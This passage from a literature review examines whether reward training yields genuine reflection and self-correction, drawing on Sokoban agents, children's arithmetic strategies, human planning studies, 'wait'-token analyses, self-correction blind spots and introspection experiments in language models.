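Adding the hypotheses improved on the progress reward by only 0.6 or 0.7 points in each model. In the two Qwen models, more than half of BARL's advantage over GRPO came from the progress reward. The saving in tokens was larger. When the researchers allowed several attempts at each problem, the smallest model needed up to 39 per cent fewer tokens with BARL than with the progress reward, and up to 50 per cent fewer than with GRPO.

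BARL uses the correct answer throughout each solution, so it relies on much more than a reward for results. The three language models had also learned from human text. These results make the Bayesian account of reflection more useful to designers, but they can't show that reflection develops from outcome reward alone.

### Planning in Sokoban

The bandit agents learn by taking an action and observing the result. Thinking provides no new information from outside, but *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* notes that it lets an agent make better use of the information it already has, which is often worth the time.

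Sokoban is a good test of this. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early move can make the puzzle impossible. The whole board is visible, so the agent has nothing to discover by exploring, but it still has to work out what its moves will lead to.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by reward. The network was well suited to repeated computation, but they gave it no search procedure or other planning method, and no examples of human play. The trained agent solved more puzzles when the researchers let its network run for extra steps before its first move. Its weights and the board were the same, so the improvement came from the extra computation.

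Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such an agent also gains extra time to compute. In difficult positions, it sometimes paced in circles and returned to where it had started without moving any boxes. Each circle gave the network several more steps of computation.

Every step carries a small penalty, so pacing has to improve the agent's chances of success enough to make up for it. If each step subtracts 0.1 and solving the puzzle earns 10, a circle of four steps increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points. The theory of thought actions allows for this behaviour when a network can't work out the best move in a single step. The agent used ordinary moves as thoughts, much as the gridworld agent without letters had done.

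Extra time could help a network in ways other than planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside the network itself. They trained simple classifiers on the agent's hidden state to predict its future moves and the paths along which it would push the boxes. Routes formed and changed as the network computed, and they interpret this as proposing and evaluating plans. When they altered the representation of a plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match, so the plans were guiding its moves.

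In Demski's terms, this is much closer to search than anything in the bandit experiments. It also goes further than the argument from elementary theory, because the fact that a good Sokoban policy has to choose moves that work out well later doesn't imply that the network must compare plans to find them.

### Which kinds of self-improvement they achieve

The Sokoban agents learned to get better results by thinking longer, without human reasoning to copy. The agent that paces also has some control over how much it thinks. Reward taught it to spend time on computation, though it may be responding to a learned sign of difficulty rather than judging that its plan needs more work.

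Whether these networks correct themselves depends on what counts as their reasoning. A network that forms a route, finds that it fails and replaces it before moving has corrected a wrong step without outside help. The plans that Bush and colleagues describe come close to this. But their agent evaluates routes for boxes, and there is no sign that it evaluates how it searches for them. The bandit agents don't qualify, because feedback from the machine shows them when they have chosen badly.

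The bandit and maze agents were trained to learn from earlier attempts while their weights stayed fixed, and the bandit agents clearly do. The agent that adapts to how quickly the arms change goes a little further, because its experience changes how strongly it responds to later results.

None of these agents improves its own thinking in the most demanding sense. The bandit agent starts every episode with an empty hidden state and has to work out again how quickly the arms are changing. Only the procedure in its weights persists, and the optimiser put it there. Keeping the hidden state between episodes wouldn't necessarily help, because a learned procedure may fail on sequences longer than those in its training, as Ortega and colleagues point out.

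## How people come to improve their own thinking

People seem to show that self-analysis can develop without being rewarded directly. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving offspring, whether or not they examined their own thoughts. Yet people notice when they are confused, distrust their first answers and change how they study. If selection for reproduction could produce minds that do this, perhaps training that rewards only right answers could too.

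This comparison omits Byrnes's distinction between evolution and learning within one lifetime. Natural selection is more like a search over many network designs than the training of one network, while learning within a lifetime is much closer to training an agent by reward. Human introspection may show that selection can build a brain capable of self-analysis, but it doesn't follow that rewarding results would produce self-analysis in a brain that hadn't inherited that capacity. What people learn during their own lives is better evidence of what rewarding results can produce.

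### Children who find a shorter way to add

Many children first learn to add with the sum strategy, counting out each number on their fingers and then counting all the fingers. Older children use the min strategy, which starts from the larger number and counts on by the smaller one. Many use a shortcut in between. For 2 + 5, the three strategies look like this:

| Strategy | What the child counts | Number words spoken |
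|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 to 2, 1 to 5, then 1 to 7 | 14 |
| Shortcut sum | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Min | "Five, six, seven" | 3 |

Schools teach the sum strategy, but children seem to invent the min strategy. The best evidence for this is a 1989 study by the psychologists Siegler and Jenkins, described in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991). They interviewed eight children aged four and five every week for 11 weeks and gave them about 15 addition problems each time. After each problem, they told the child whether the answer was right, gave a gold star if it was, and asked how the child had got it. All eight children came to use the shortcut sum strategy, and seven came to use the min strategy. The videotapes show no sign that the interviewer helped them.

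The children also did not need to fail before discovering the min strategy. Siegler and Jenkins included problems such as 23 + 1, which are hard to do by counting fingers, hoping the difficulty would prompt a discovery. But most of the children first used the min strategy on easy problems such as 4 + 1 and 5 + 2, and some had already solved the same problem the old way. The hard problems later led children who already knew the min strategy to use it much more.

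The gold stars can't fully explain the change, because the sum strategy already earned them. The min strategy's main advantage was saving effort, which a child can notice on a single problem. This may be why fewer than 200 problems were enough for the children. The benefit of a check, by contrast, shows up only as a higher success rate, which took about 93 checked attempts to detect in the earlier example. The role of effort also limits the comparison with language models. If a model's reward depends only on the right answer, with no penalty for length, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 14 steps or three.

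It's unclear how much the children analysed what they were doing. One called the new method a "smart answer", while others denied using it even when the videotape showed that they had. Children who seemed aware of their discovery went on to use it in about 60 per cent of the problems they solved by counting, compared with less than 10 per cent for the others. Awareness may help children keep using a new method even if they don't need it to find one. But the two groups together included only seven children, and the interviewer repeatedly asked how they got each answer, which may have encouraged them to reflect.

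### How much self-monitoring the discovery needs

The children rarely tried methods that give wrong answers, such as counting the same number twice, although random trial and error should produce many such mistakes. In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) concluded that neither self-monitoring nor learned association alone could explain the pattern, and proposed that the two interact.

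Shrager and Siegler (1998), in *SCADS*, built a computer model that finds the same addition strategies as children, in the same order, without trial and error or prior failure. The model starts with the sum strategy and a memory for answers. One component generates new strategies, and another rejects those that don't meet the requirements of correct addition. Shrager and Siegler built in this filter, so the model shows how self-monitoring could guide discovery, but not that an agent could acquire self-monitoring by being rewarded for results.

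Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, object that nobody has explained how children could know what makes a strategy correct before mastering addition. *The Application and Development of an Addition Goal Sketch* (2006) tested whether 20 kindergarten children had this knowledge. The theory predicts that children who have it will recognise counting on from a number as a correct method, but the results did not support this.

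Hansen and colleagues replaced the filter with ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave their model the sum strategy and a weak tendency to keep counting once it had started. Sometimes the model carried on counting from the first number instead of starting again at one for the second. This happened to give the right answer with less work, so training strengthened it. The model also learned to recall a number of fingers without counting them out, and to start with the larger number because doing so brought the reward sooner. It got 13.4 per cent of problems wrong, compared with about 15 per cent for the children, and it avoided the conceptual mistakes that people had expected from trial and error.

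This supports the view that training selects thinking the agent can already do. The min strategy was new, but it came from combining familiar habits, much as the gridworld agent combined routes it already knew. However, the model covered only sums up to five, and on 13 per cent of problems it used a mixed strategy that Hansen and colleagues had not seen reported in children. The model also shows only that a filter is unnecessary, and children may still have one. In another experiment, children who had not yet discovered the min strategy rated it above an incorrect one when they saw it. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a learned prediction of reward could produce the same judgement, but they had not yet tested this.

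Jones and VanLehn's model also discovers the strategies without any principles of addition. But a user tells it whether individual steps have worked, which gives it much more information than a reward at the end would.

### Learning to plan from results

*Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback* (Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) tested whether adults learn from results how far ahead to plan. In the experiment, 304 people chose routes between six cities. Each flight earned or lost a known amount, and a flight that looked good now could lead to losses later. After three practice problems, everyone solved ten that required four flights.

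For one group, planning all the way to the end always earned money and planning less far always lost it. For the other group, Krueger and colleagues added a random amount to every route's payoff in half the problems and subtracted a random amount in the rest. The best route stayed the same, but even a perfect planner lost at least $10 after a subtraction, and even a short-sighted one gained at least $10 after an addition.

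The group with informative rewards improved significantly over the ten problems, and the other group did not. With four flights left, the first group planned an average of 2.96 steps ahead and the second 2.65. The argument from reward therefore holds for people as long as results reflect the quality of their planning. The evidence for a difference in learning is weaker than it looks, because Krueger and colleagues tested each group's improvement separately and don't report comparing the two rates directly.

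The random amounts would not have affected GRPO. Suppose a good route earns $30 and a bad one loses $10. If both results drop by $50, the routes lose $20 and $60. Someone who tries only the good route sees a loss and may conclude that planning was useless. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, and in that comparison the good route is still $40 ahead. People usually live through a situation once, so they face a harder credit assignment problem than many language models do.

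*Learning to make better decisions*, from Lieder's work, notes that in everyday life immediate pleasure reinforces bad habits and people rarely get informative feedback about their thinking.

### Feedback on the planning itself

In a second experiment, Krueger and colleagues gave 324 people misleading rewards of this kind. After each practice problem, the researchers told half of them how far ahead they seemed to have planned, and made them wait longer the less they had planned. Someone who planned only one step of a three-step problem waited 21 seconds. Only the group with feedback improved during practice.

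Once the feedback stopped, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.063). Even that figure overstates the evidence for an advantage, because it comes from a one-sided test that treats each person's four answers as independent. The feedback was indirect, because Krueger and colleagues inferred people's planning from the routes they chose.

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting a reward at each location. The rewards were hidden, and participants paid $1 for each one they revealed, which made their planning visible. Rewards ranged from −4 to 4 at the first step and from −48 to 48 at the last, so the best plan was to reveal the final rewards first and stop on finding a 48.

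A computer program worked out the value of every possible click. If a participant made a poor one, the program imposed a delay that grew with the size of the mistake and highlighted a better choice:

size of mistake = value of the best available click − value of the click made

A second group got similar feedback on its first move, and a third got none. All groups then took a test without feedback. On the scale below, 0 is the result of choosing at random and 100 is the best possible or a close estimate of it:

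| Test | People | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight task | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight task a day later | 248 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with equal rewards at every step | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 710 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, people without feedback gradually learned to look at the far ends first, and by the test they did so 66 per cent of the time. They learned most of this from results alone. Feedback on planning raised the figure to 98 per cent. Feedback on moves didn't help, probably because the program judged moves using rewards the participant had not uncovered, so it could penalise a sensible choice that turned out badly.

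A further experiment with 417 people complicates this apparently strong support for rewarding self-analysis directly. People scored 87.5 with both the delay and the advice, compared with 75.8 without feedback. They scored 77.7 with the delay alone and 71.8 with the advice alone, neither significantly different from the score without feedback. The delay, which acts as the reward, achieved little by itself. The advice supplied knowledge the learner lacked, as the stronger judge did in the experiments of Wang, Song and colleagues on rewarding the quality of reflection.

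The feedback also judged how people planned, not how well they examined their own planning, so the evidence supports process rewards more than rewards for self-analysis. In a follow-up, Callaway and colleagues found that people kept using the strategy where it had no particular advantage. The participants had learned a specific method but not when to use it.

The learners were adults who already knew how to plan, and ten practice problems could hardly have created that ability. The results therefore also fit the selection view. The clicks also differ from a language model's thoughts, because each click reveals something new about the world. Lieder's group relies on clicks because, as *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* explains, different plans can lead to the same choice, and people's accounts of their own thinking can be incomplete or wrong.

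### What people learn from each other

None of these experiments shows where people's ability to monitor themselves comes from. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue that much of it comes from other people. They distinguish automatic monitoring, which makes a skilled typist slow down slightly after hitting a wrong key, from conscious monitoring, which lets the typist know and say "I made a mistake." They accept that infants may inherit a basic form of automatic monitoring, but think that people learn the conscious form largely through culture.

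According to one account, people have to learn what their feelings of certainty and doubt mean. For example, people usually take a statement that is easy to read as more likely to be true. When experimenters showed them false statements that were easy to read and true ones that were hard to read, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give similar lessons when they warn pupils to reread a test question that seems too easy. In school experiments, teaching children to set goals and question themselves improved their reading and mathematics.

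In one training study, people received feedback on their confidence in a visual task, and their confidence then matched their accuracy better in a memory task as well. This feedback resembles the bonus for honest verdicts in RefGRPO. The study is better evidence for rewarding self-analysis than the planning experiments are, because its feedback was about people's judgements of their own performance.

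But these studies show only that people can learn self-monitoring from others, not that they have to. Heyes and colleagues also say there is less evidence for their stronger claim, that cultures have refined self-monitoring over generations as people copied the versions that worked best. Twin studies could help separate genetic inheritance from teaching, but at the time nobody had used them to study how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy.

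If Heyes and colleagues are right, the human case is poor evidence that a lone agent would learn to analyse itself from results, because a child inherits some automatic monitoring and then has years of help in interpreting it. A parent who asks "Are you sure?" is responding to the child's own doubt, and the child soon finds out whether that doubt was justified. Language models also acquire habits of reflection from other people, but they do so by learning to predict text about those people's doubts and mistakes. A model trained this way still has to learn which of its own internal signals the same words should describe.

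## Whether reflection tracks and improves the reasoning

A language model can learn words of doubt from people and still use them in the wrong places. To find out whether reflection improves a model's reasoning, researchers can compare the first answer it reaches with its final one. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four possible transitions. Here they are for two imaginary models that answer 100 questions and write "wait" once in each answer:

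| First answer → final answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 57 | 48 |
| Right → wrong | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong → right | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong → wrong | 28 | 35 |

Both models get 60 first answers right. Reflection raises Model A's score to 69 and lowers Model B's to 53, because:

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

Both models write "wait" 100 times, so counting the word doesn't distinguish them. Before Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers, it behaved like Model B, making correct answers wrong far more often than it fixed wrong ones.

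### Reflection that changes nothing

Base models write reflective phrases even before reinforcement learning, but this reflection doesn't necessarily lead to a right answer. Liu and colleagues report this in a blog post, after sampling eight answers to each of 500 mathematics questions from several families of base models. They call reflection that doesn't lead to a right answer superficial self-reflection. One would expect this from a model that has learned where people write "let me check" but can't yet check reliably.

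After further training, much of a model's reflection still doesn't change its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models, four trained by reinforcement learning and four by imitating other models' solutions. A separate language model marked every line in their solutions to mathematics problems that contained a possible final answer. Human reviewers accepted 94 per cent of a sample of 426 marks. Kang and colleagues treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, and mostly under 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up between 16.8 and 47.8 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

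These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is. If most first answers are right, even a perfect checker will mostly confirm them. A model that corrects its answer once and then confirms it nine times gets a corrective share of only 10 per cent, even though the correction decided the result. The count also starts at the first answer, so it leaves out any mistake the model caught before giving that answer.

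Better evidence of waste is that the models rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. By the earlier calculation, checking adds least on easy problems, where first answers are nearly always right. A reward that ignores length does little to discourage this. When Kang and colleagues stopped the reflection early, the models used 24.5 per cent fewer tokens and accuracy fell by less than 2.9 per cent. A loss near that limit would be about as large as the whole benefit of reflection, so some of the checks they cut were probably useful.

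Reflection can also help without correcting mistakes. Kang and colleagues cut other models' solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version. Every version contained 28 million tokens and only correct solutions. The models trained on six answers per solution scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several routes to the same result. If so, the models learned from the copied reflection how to solve problems rather than how to find their own mistakes.

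### Reflection that does harm

While applying zero-RL to Qwen2.5-32B, a team at Alibaba, Qwen Pilot (2026), saw the model reach a right answer, start an unnecessary check and switch to a wrong one. The team calls this an "Oops Moment", the opposite of an "aha moment". In one example, the model had the right answer, 3507, but wrote "Wait, let me double check", added conditions that were not part of the problem and answered 15. In another, it wrote that it would re-examine the problem and changed its answer from 11 to 17.

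Such examples show that reflection can do harm, but even a useful check can be expected to do some. For every 100 questions, the discriminating check in the earlier example corrects 12 wrong answers and spoils 2.4 right ones on average. A check like this should survive training on results as long as it corrects more answers than it spoils. Judging the Alibaba model's habit therefore requires counting its corrections and spoiled answers on the same set of problems.

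### Whether reflection follows errors

Ordinary transcripts make it hard to tell whether a model reflects *because* something is wrong, since nobody controls where the errors occur. Kou and colleagues therefore took the opening steps of a solution, made a copy with one arithmetic mistake, and had the model continue both versions. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

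The hit rate is how often the word follows an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it follows correct work. A model can raise its hit rate just by writing "wait" everywhere, so Kou and colleagues used two measures from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0 and 84 per cent at about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is 0 when the word is equally common after errors and after correct work, and rises as the two cases separate. The second, c, falls as the model becomes readier to write the word in either case. Zero-RL on the OLMo-3 base model had these effects:

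| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Training made "wait" a better sign of error, although it also made false alarms more common. Kou and colleagues had predicted that repetition would make the word lose its meaning. The pattern was similar when they counted every phrase that can open a revision, such as "hmm" or "actually", and d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. Because the reward covered only results, this is some of the most direct support for the prediction that outcome reward favours checks that separate right from wrong.

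The improvement did not appear in every model. In two OLMo-3 models fine-tuned on reasoning before reinforcement learning, d′ for all these phrases rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger one. The test also covers only arithmetic errors that someone else inserted. A model may be worse at noticing its own mistakes or a poor choice of method.

If errors are rare, a model will write "wait" mostly after correct steps, even if it is more likely to do so after wrong ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. The trained model would write "wait" after about 37 of the wrong steps and 241 of the 950 right ones, so only about 13 per cent of its "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11 per cent for the base model. This could explain how "wait" can track errors even though most reflection, as Kang and colleagues found, merely confirms an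 answer.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word "Wait" affects what a model writes next. They inserted "Wait," after correct steps and had a language model judge whether the next three sentences revised the step. The trained model revised the step 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent after the neutral word "Next,". For the base model, the figures were 11.7 and 5.0 per cent. "Wait" therefore seems to prompt revision, although Kou and colleagues are uncertain about the size of the effect. Fewer than 1 per cent of these needless revisions replaced a right value with a wrong one, so most only used up tokens.

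### Whether reflection follows changes of belief

A model might also write "wait" when its internal activity shows no sign of doubt. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. Running the probe at each step gives a rough record of which answer the model favours and how strongly.

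On easy multiple-choice questions, the probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before it appeared in the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, even though the probe had given the final answer a probability above 90 per cent from the start. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text converged on the answer at about the same rate, which suggests that writing out the reasoning helped the model reach it.

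The model changed course more often when it was less certain. In 215 of 522 responses to the easier questions, the probe's reading stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Those responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or retreats per 100 steps, while the others contained 4.5. In a question about Python, for example, the model first favoured an answer that suited Python 2, then noticed that the question specified Python 3, and its written answer and the probe's reading changed together.

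The paper's abstract claims that changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a difference of about two to one. Hard questions may also produce both uncertainty and reflective language, without one causing the other. When Boppana and colleagues compared the timing within responses, they found no consistent pattern. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in belief on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, while in another model, GPT-OSS, reflection seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed considerably depending on how many steps counted as "near" a shift. Reflection is therefore a fair sign that a response involved uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's belief shifted.

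### Changing how much a model reflects

If reflection helps, then increasing it should raise accuracy and suppressing it should lower accuracy. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, tested this by altering models' internal activity as they wrote. They recorded the activity just before a model wrote "wait", and the activity at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, when no reflection followed. Subtracting the average of the second from the average of the first gives a direction associated with reflection:

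new activity = old activity + α × (overlap of old activity with the direction) × direction

A positive α makes the model reflect more and a negative α makes it reflect less. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also tried appending the word "wait" when a model was about to finish. Accuracy on 500 competition problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets, was:

| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" appended | More reflection | Less reflection |
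|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) | |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |

The two ordinary models improved by 12 points or more. Length can't explain this, because appending "wait" also made answers longer but helped little or not at all. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which already reflects constantly, gained only 0.8 points from writing two and a half times as much. When Zhu and colleagues suppressed its reflection, it lost 1.5 points and used about a third fewer tokens. Pushing a smaller model too strongly towards reflection lowered its accuracy, as one would expect once extra checks start to disrupt good answers.

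These experiments change reflection directly, so they are better evidence than a correlation between "wait" and success. But the direction may also make a model work in smaller steps or attempt a problem more thoroughly from the start, so an overall rise in accuracy could come from better first answers rather than corrected ones. Nor did the method raise scores in every subject. Qwen2.5-7B's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 16.2 to 14.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

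### Why models miss their own errors

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the error. In the other, the error appeared in the model's own unfinished answer, and the model could continue from there. Tsui measured the gap as follows:

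blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui found that 14 models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent when correcting their own errors. A model would have a blind spot of 65 per cent if it corrected 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own answer. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. For example, a model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but left the same error in its own answer.

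Appending "Wait" to the faulty answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training. The models could evidently correct their errors but hardly ever did so unprompted. In Hanna and Corrado's terms, the better sub-policy existed but the chance of switching to it was very small. Tsui traces this to the fine-tuning data. The typical example contained no words of correction in the ordinary datasets examined, but in two of the datasets made from reasoning models' output it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

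Tsui also found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the two versions of the test, and pushing the activity along it made models correct more of their own errors. Tsui ties this direction to a text's role in the conversation, not to a sense of authorship, because the two versions differ in more than who made the mistake. When the user makes the mistake, the model has to write a reply, but when the mistake ends the model's own answer, the most likely continuation is often to stop. "Wait" may help partly by preventing the model from stopping.

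The blind spot also matters less for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been unable to see what was wrong with the rest, in which case more reflection would not have helped.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They represent the way an error spreads through a model's activity by a matrix, and let ρ be the size of its largest eigenvalue. Errors grow if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. One theorem states that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. Another states that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the word's effect, κ, satisfies:

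κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The two theorems are inconsistent. At ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.33, but the first theorem implies there is no blind spot. At ρ = 1.5 there is a blind spot, but the threshold is −0.2, so any word would remove it. The proof of the second theorem derives the opposite inequality and then reverses it without justification. The first proof also assumes that a user's error enters the model as text while the model's own error enters as a disturbance of its internal activity. In Tsui's experiment, both errors entered as text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots, but a good fit doesn't make the argument valid, and Tsui's account based on training data is better supported.

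### Whether a model can observe its own thinking

A model can find a wrong sum in its own text without introspection, by reading it as it would read anyone else's. It would need some access to its internal states to notice a fault that doesn't appear in the text. Asking the model is not enough to establish that it has this access, because a model trained on human writing can describe inner experiences whether or not the descriptions are true.

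Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by creating an internal state whose content was known. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Find the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. Tell the model that someone may have injected a "thought" into its activity.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the model's activity. On control trials, add nothing.
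4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and correctly named the concept. It did so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept, so Lindsey concludes that the model detected the injection internally. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of injections and almost never reported one on control trials. By the logic of the injected-error test, the near absence of false alarms matters more than the modest hit rate. With 20 per cent hits and, say, 1 per cent false alarms, d′ would be about 1.5. However, Lindsey warns that the model may be inventing the rest of what it says about the experience.

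Others have since found the effect in open models, with qualifications. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed earlier text, then asked it about them. The model normally denied any injection, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of one, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's guesses about which of nine concepts it had received carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits, so the model's access to the content was far from complete.

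*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) questions whether noticing an injected concept and identifying it are the same ability. In its experiments, open models often detected that something was unusual but then named a common concept instead of the injected one. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Some of the effect remained after controls for the possibility that injection simply makes a model more inclined to answer yes. A model with this kind of access might sense that its reasoning had gone wrong without being able to tell how. That would be enough to prompt a second attempt but not to repair its method.

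Nothing in these studies suggests that training rewarded the original models for detecting injected concepts. Injection is a laboratory procedure, so training would reward noticing it only if researchers deliberately set it up to. Researchers have trained other models to detect injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes teaching a seven-billion-parameter model to report injected thoughts, including concepts absent from its training. Macar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which light fine-tuning raised detection to up to 95.5 per cent and correct identification to 71.2 per cent on new concepts, with no false alarms.

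Since the ability was not trained directly, some other part of training must have produced it. Macar and colleagues find that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant that its later training created, and conclude that this training brings the ability out more than pretraining does. Developers reward many things at that stage, and some, such as admitting uncertainty, could encourage accurate self-reports in general, so introspection may be a by-product of those rewards. The experiments also leave open whether introspection contributes to reasoning, because noticing an artificial disturbance is a different task from noticing a bad argument.

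## Whether the improvement outlasts the problem

When a language model corrects a mistake, the correction exists only in the text it is writing. Each new token depends on the model's weights and on that text, so the model can use the correction for the rest of the answer. The next question starts a new text with the same weights, so the correction is lost. A correction can last only if it changes the weights, a memory that the model reads later, or the instructions it starts from.

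*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one program all week. Without a memory, it tries the same repair on Monday that broke the program on Friday.

### Keeping a correction by training on it

The simplest way to put a correction into the weights is to train the model on its own successful answers, as STaR does:

1. The model makes a mistake, notices it and goes on to reach the right result.
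2. A checker compares the result with the key and keeps the answer.
3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in that answer, given the tokens before it.
4. On a similar question, the model is now more likely to take the same steps, including the correction.

Whether a model keeps the habit of correcting its mistakes depends on how much of each answer goes into training. Suppose that on 100 questions of one kind, the model starts correctly 60 times and reaches the right result each time. It starts wrongly 40 times and recovers in 20 of those cases. Training keeps only the 80 answers that end correctly. A model that imitated them perfectly would start correctly 75 per cent of the time and recover from every wrong start, because training leaves out the 20 failures. If researchers first cut the wrong starts from the 20 corrected answers, the model would learn the corrected approaches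 and start correctly every time, but it would get no practice at recovering. Real training falls short of perfect imitation, especially on new questions.

STaR also uses problems the model fails. It gives the model the right answer, prompts it for reasoning that leads there, and then trains it on that reasoning with the hint removed. In all these cases, a separate training procedure changes the weights, and the model does not choose what to keep.

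### An agent that could change its own policy

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an agent whose actions include changing the probabilities of its own later instructions. Such a change takes time, like any other action, and earns no reward by itself. The agent has one long life in which the clock never resets, so a change it makes during one problem carries over to the next unless something undoes it.

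The success-story algorithm decides what to undo. The agent saves its old settings before each change, and from time to time the algorithm compares rates of reward. Let R(t) be the total reward by time *t*, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times from which the surviving changes date. The changes may stay only if:

R(t) / t < (R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂)) / (t − t₂) < …

The agent must have earned reward faster since the first surviving change than over its whole life, faster still since the second, and so on. The algorithm tests the latest change first and undoes changes, restoring the old settings, until those that remain meet this condition.

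Suppose an agent makes change A at time 100 and change B at time 200:

| Time | Total reward | Rate over whole life | Rate since A | Rate since B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | | | Makes change A |
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | | Keeps A, makes change B |
| 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.15 | Undoes B, keeps A |

The agent earned reward faster after B than at the start of its life, but B still fails because the reward rate since A is higher than the rate since B.

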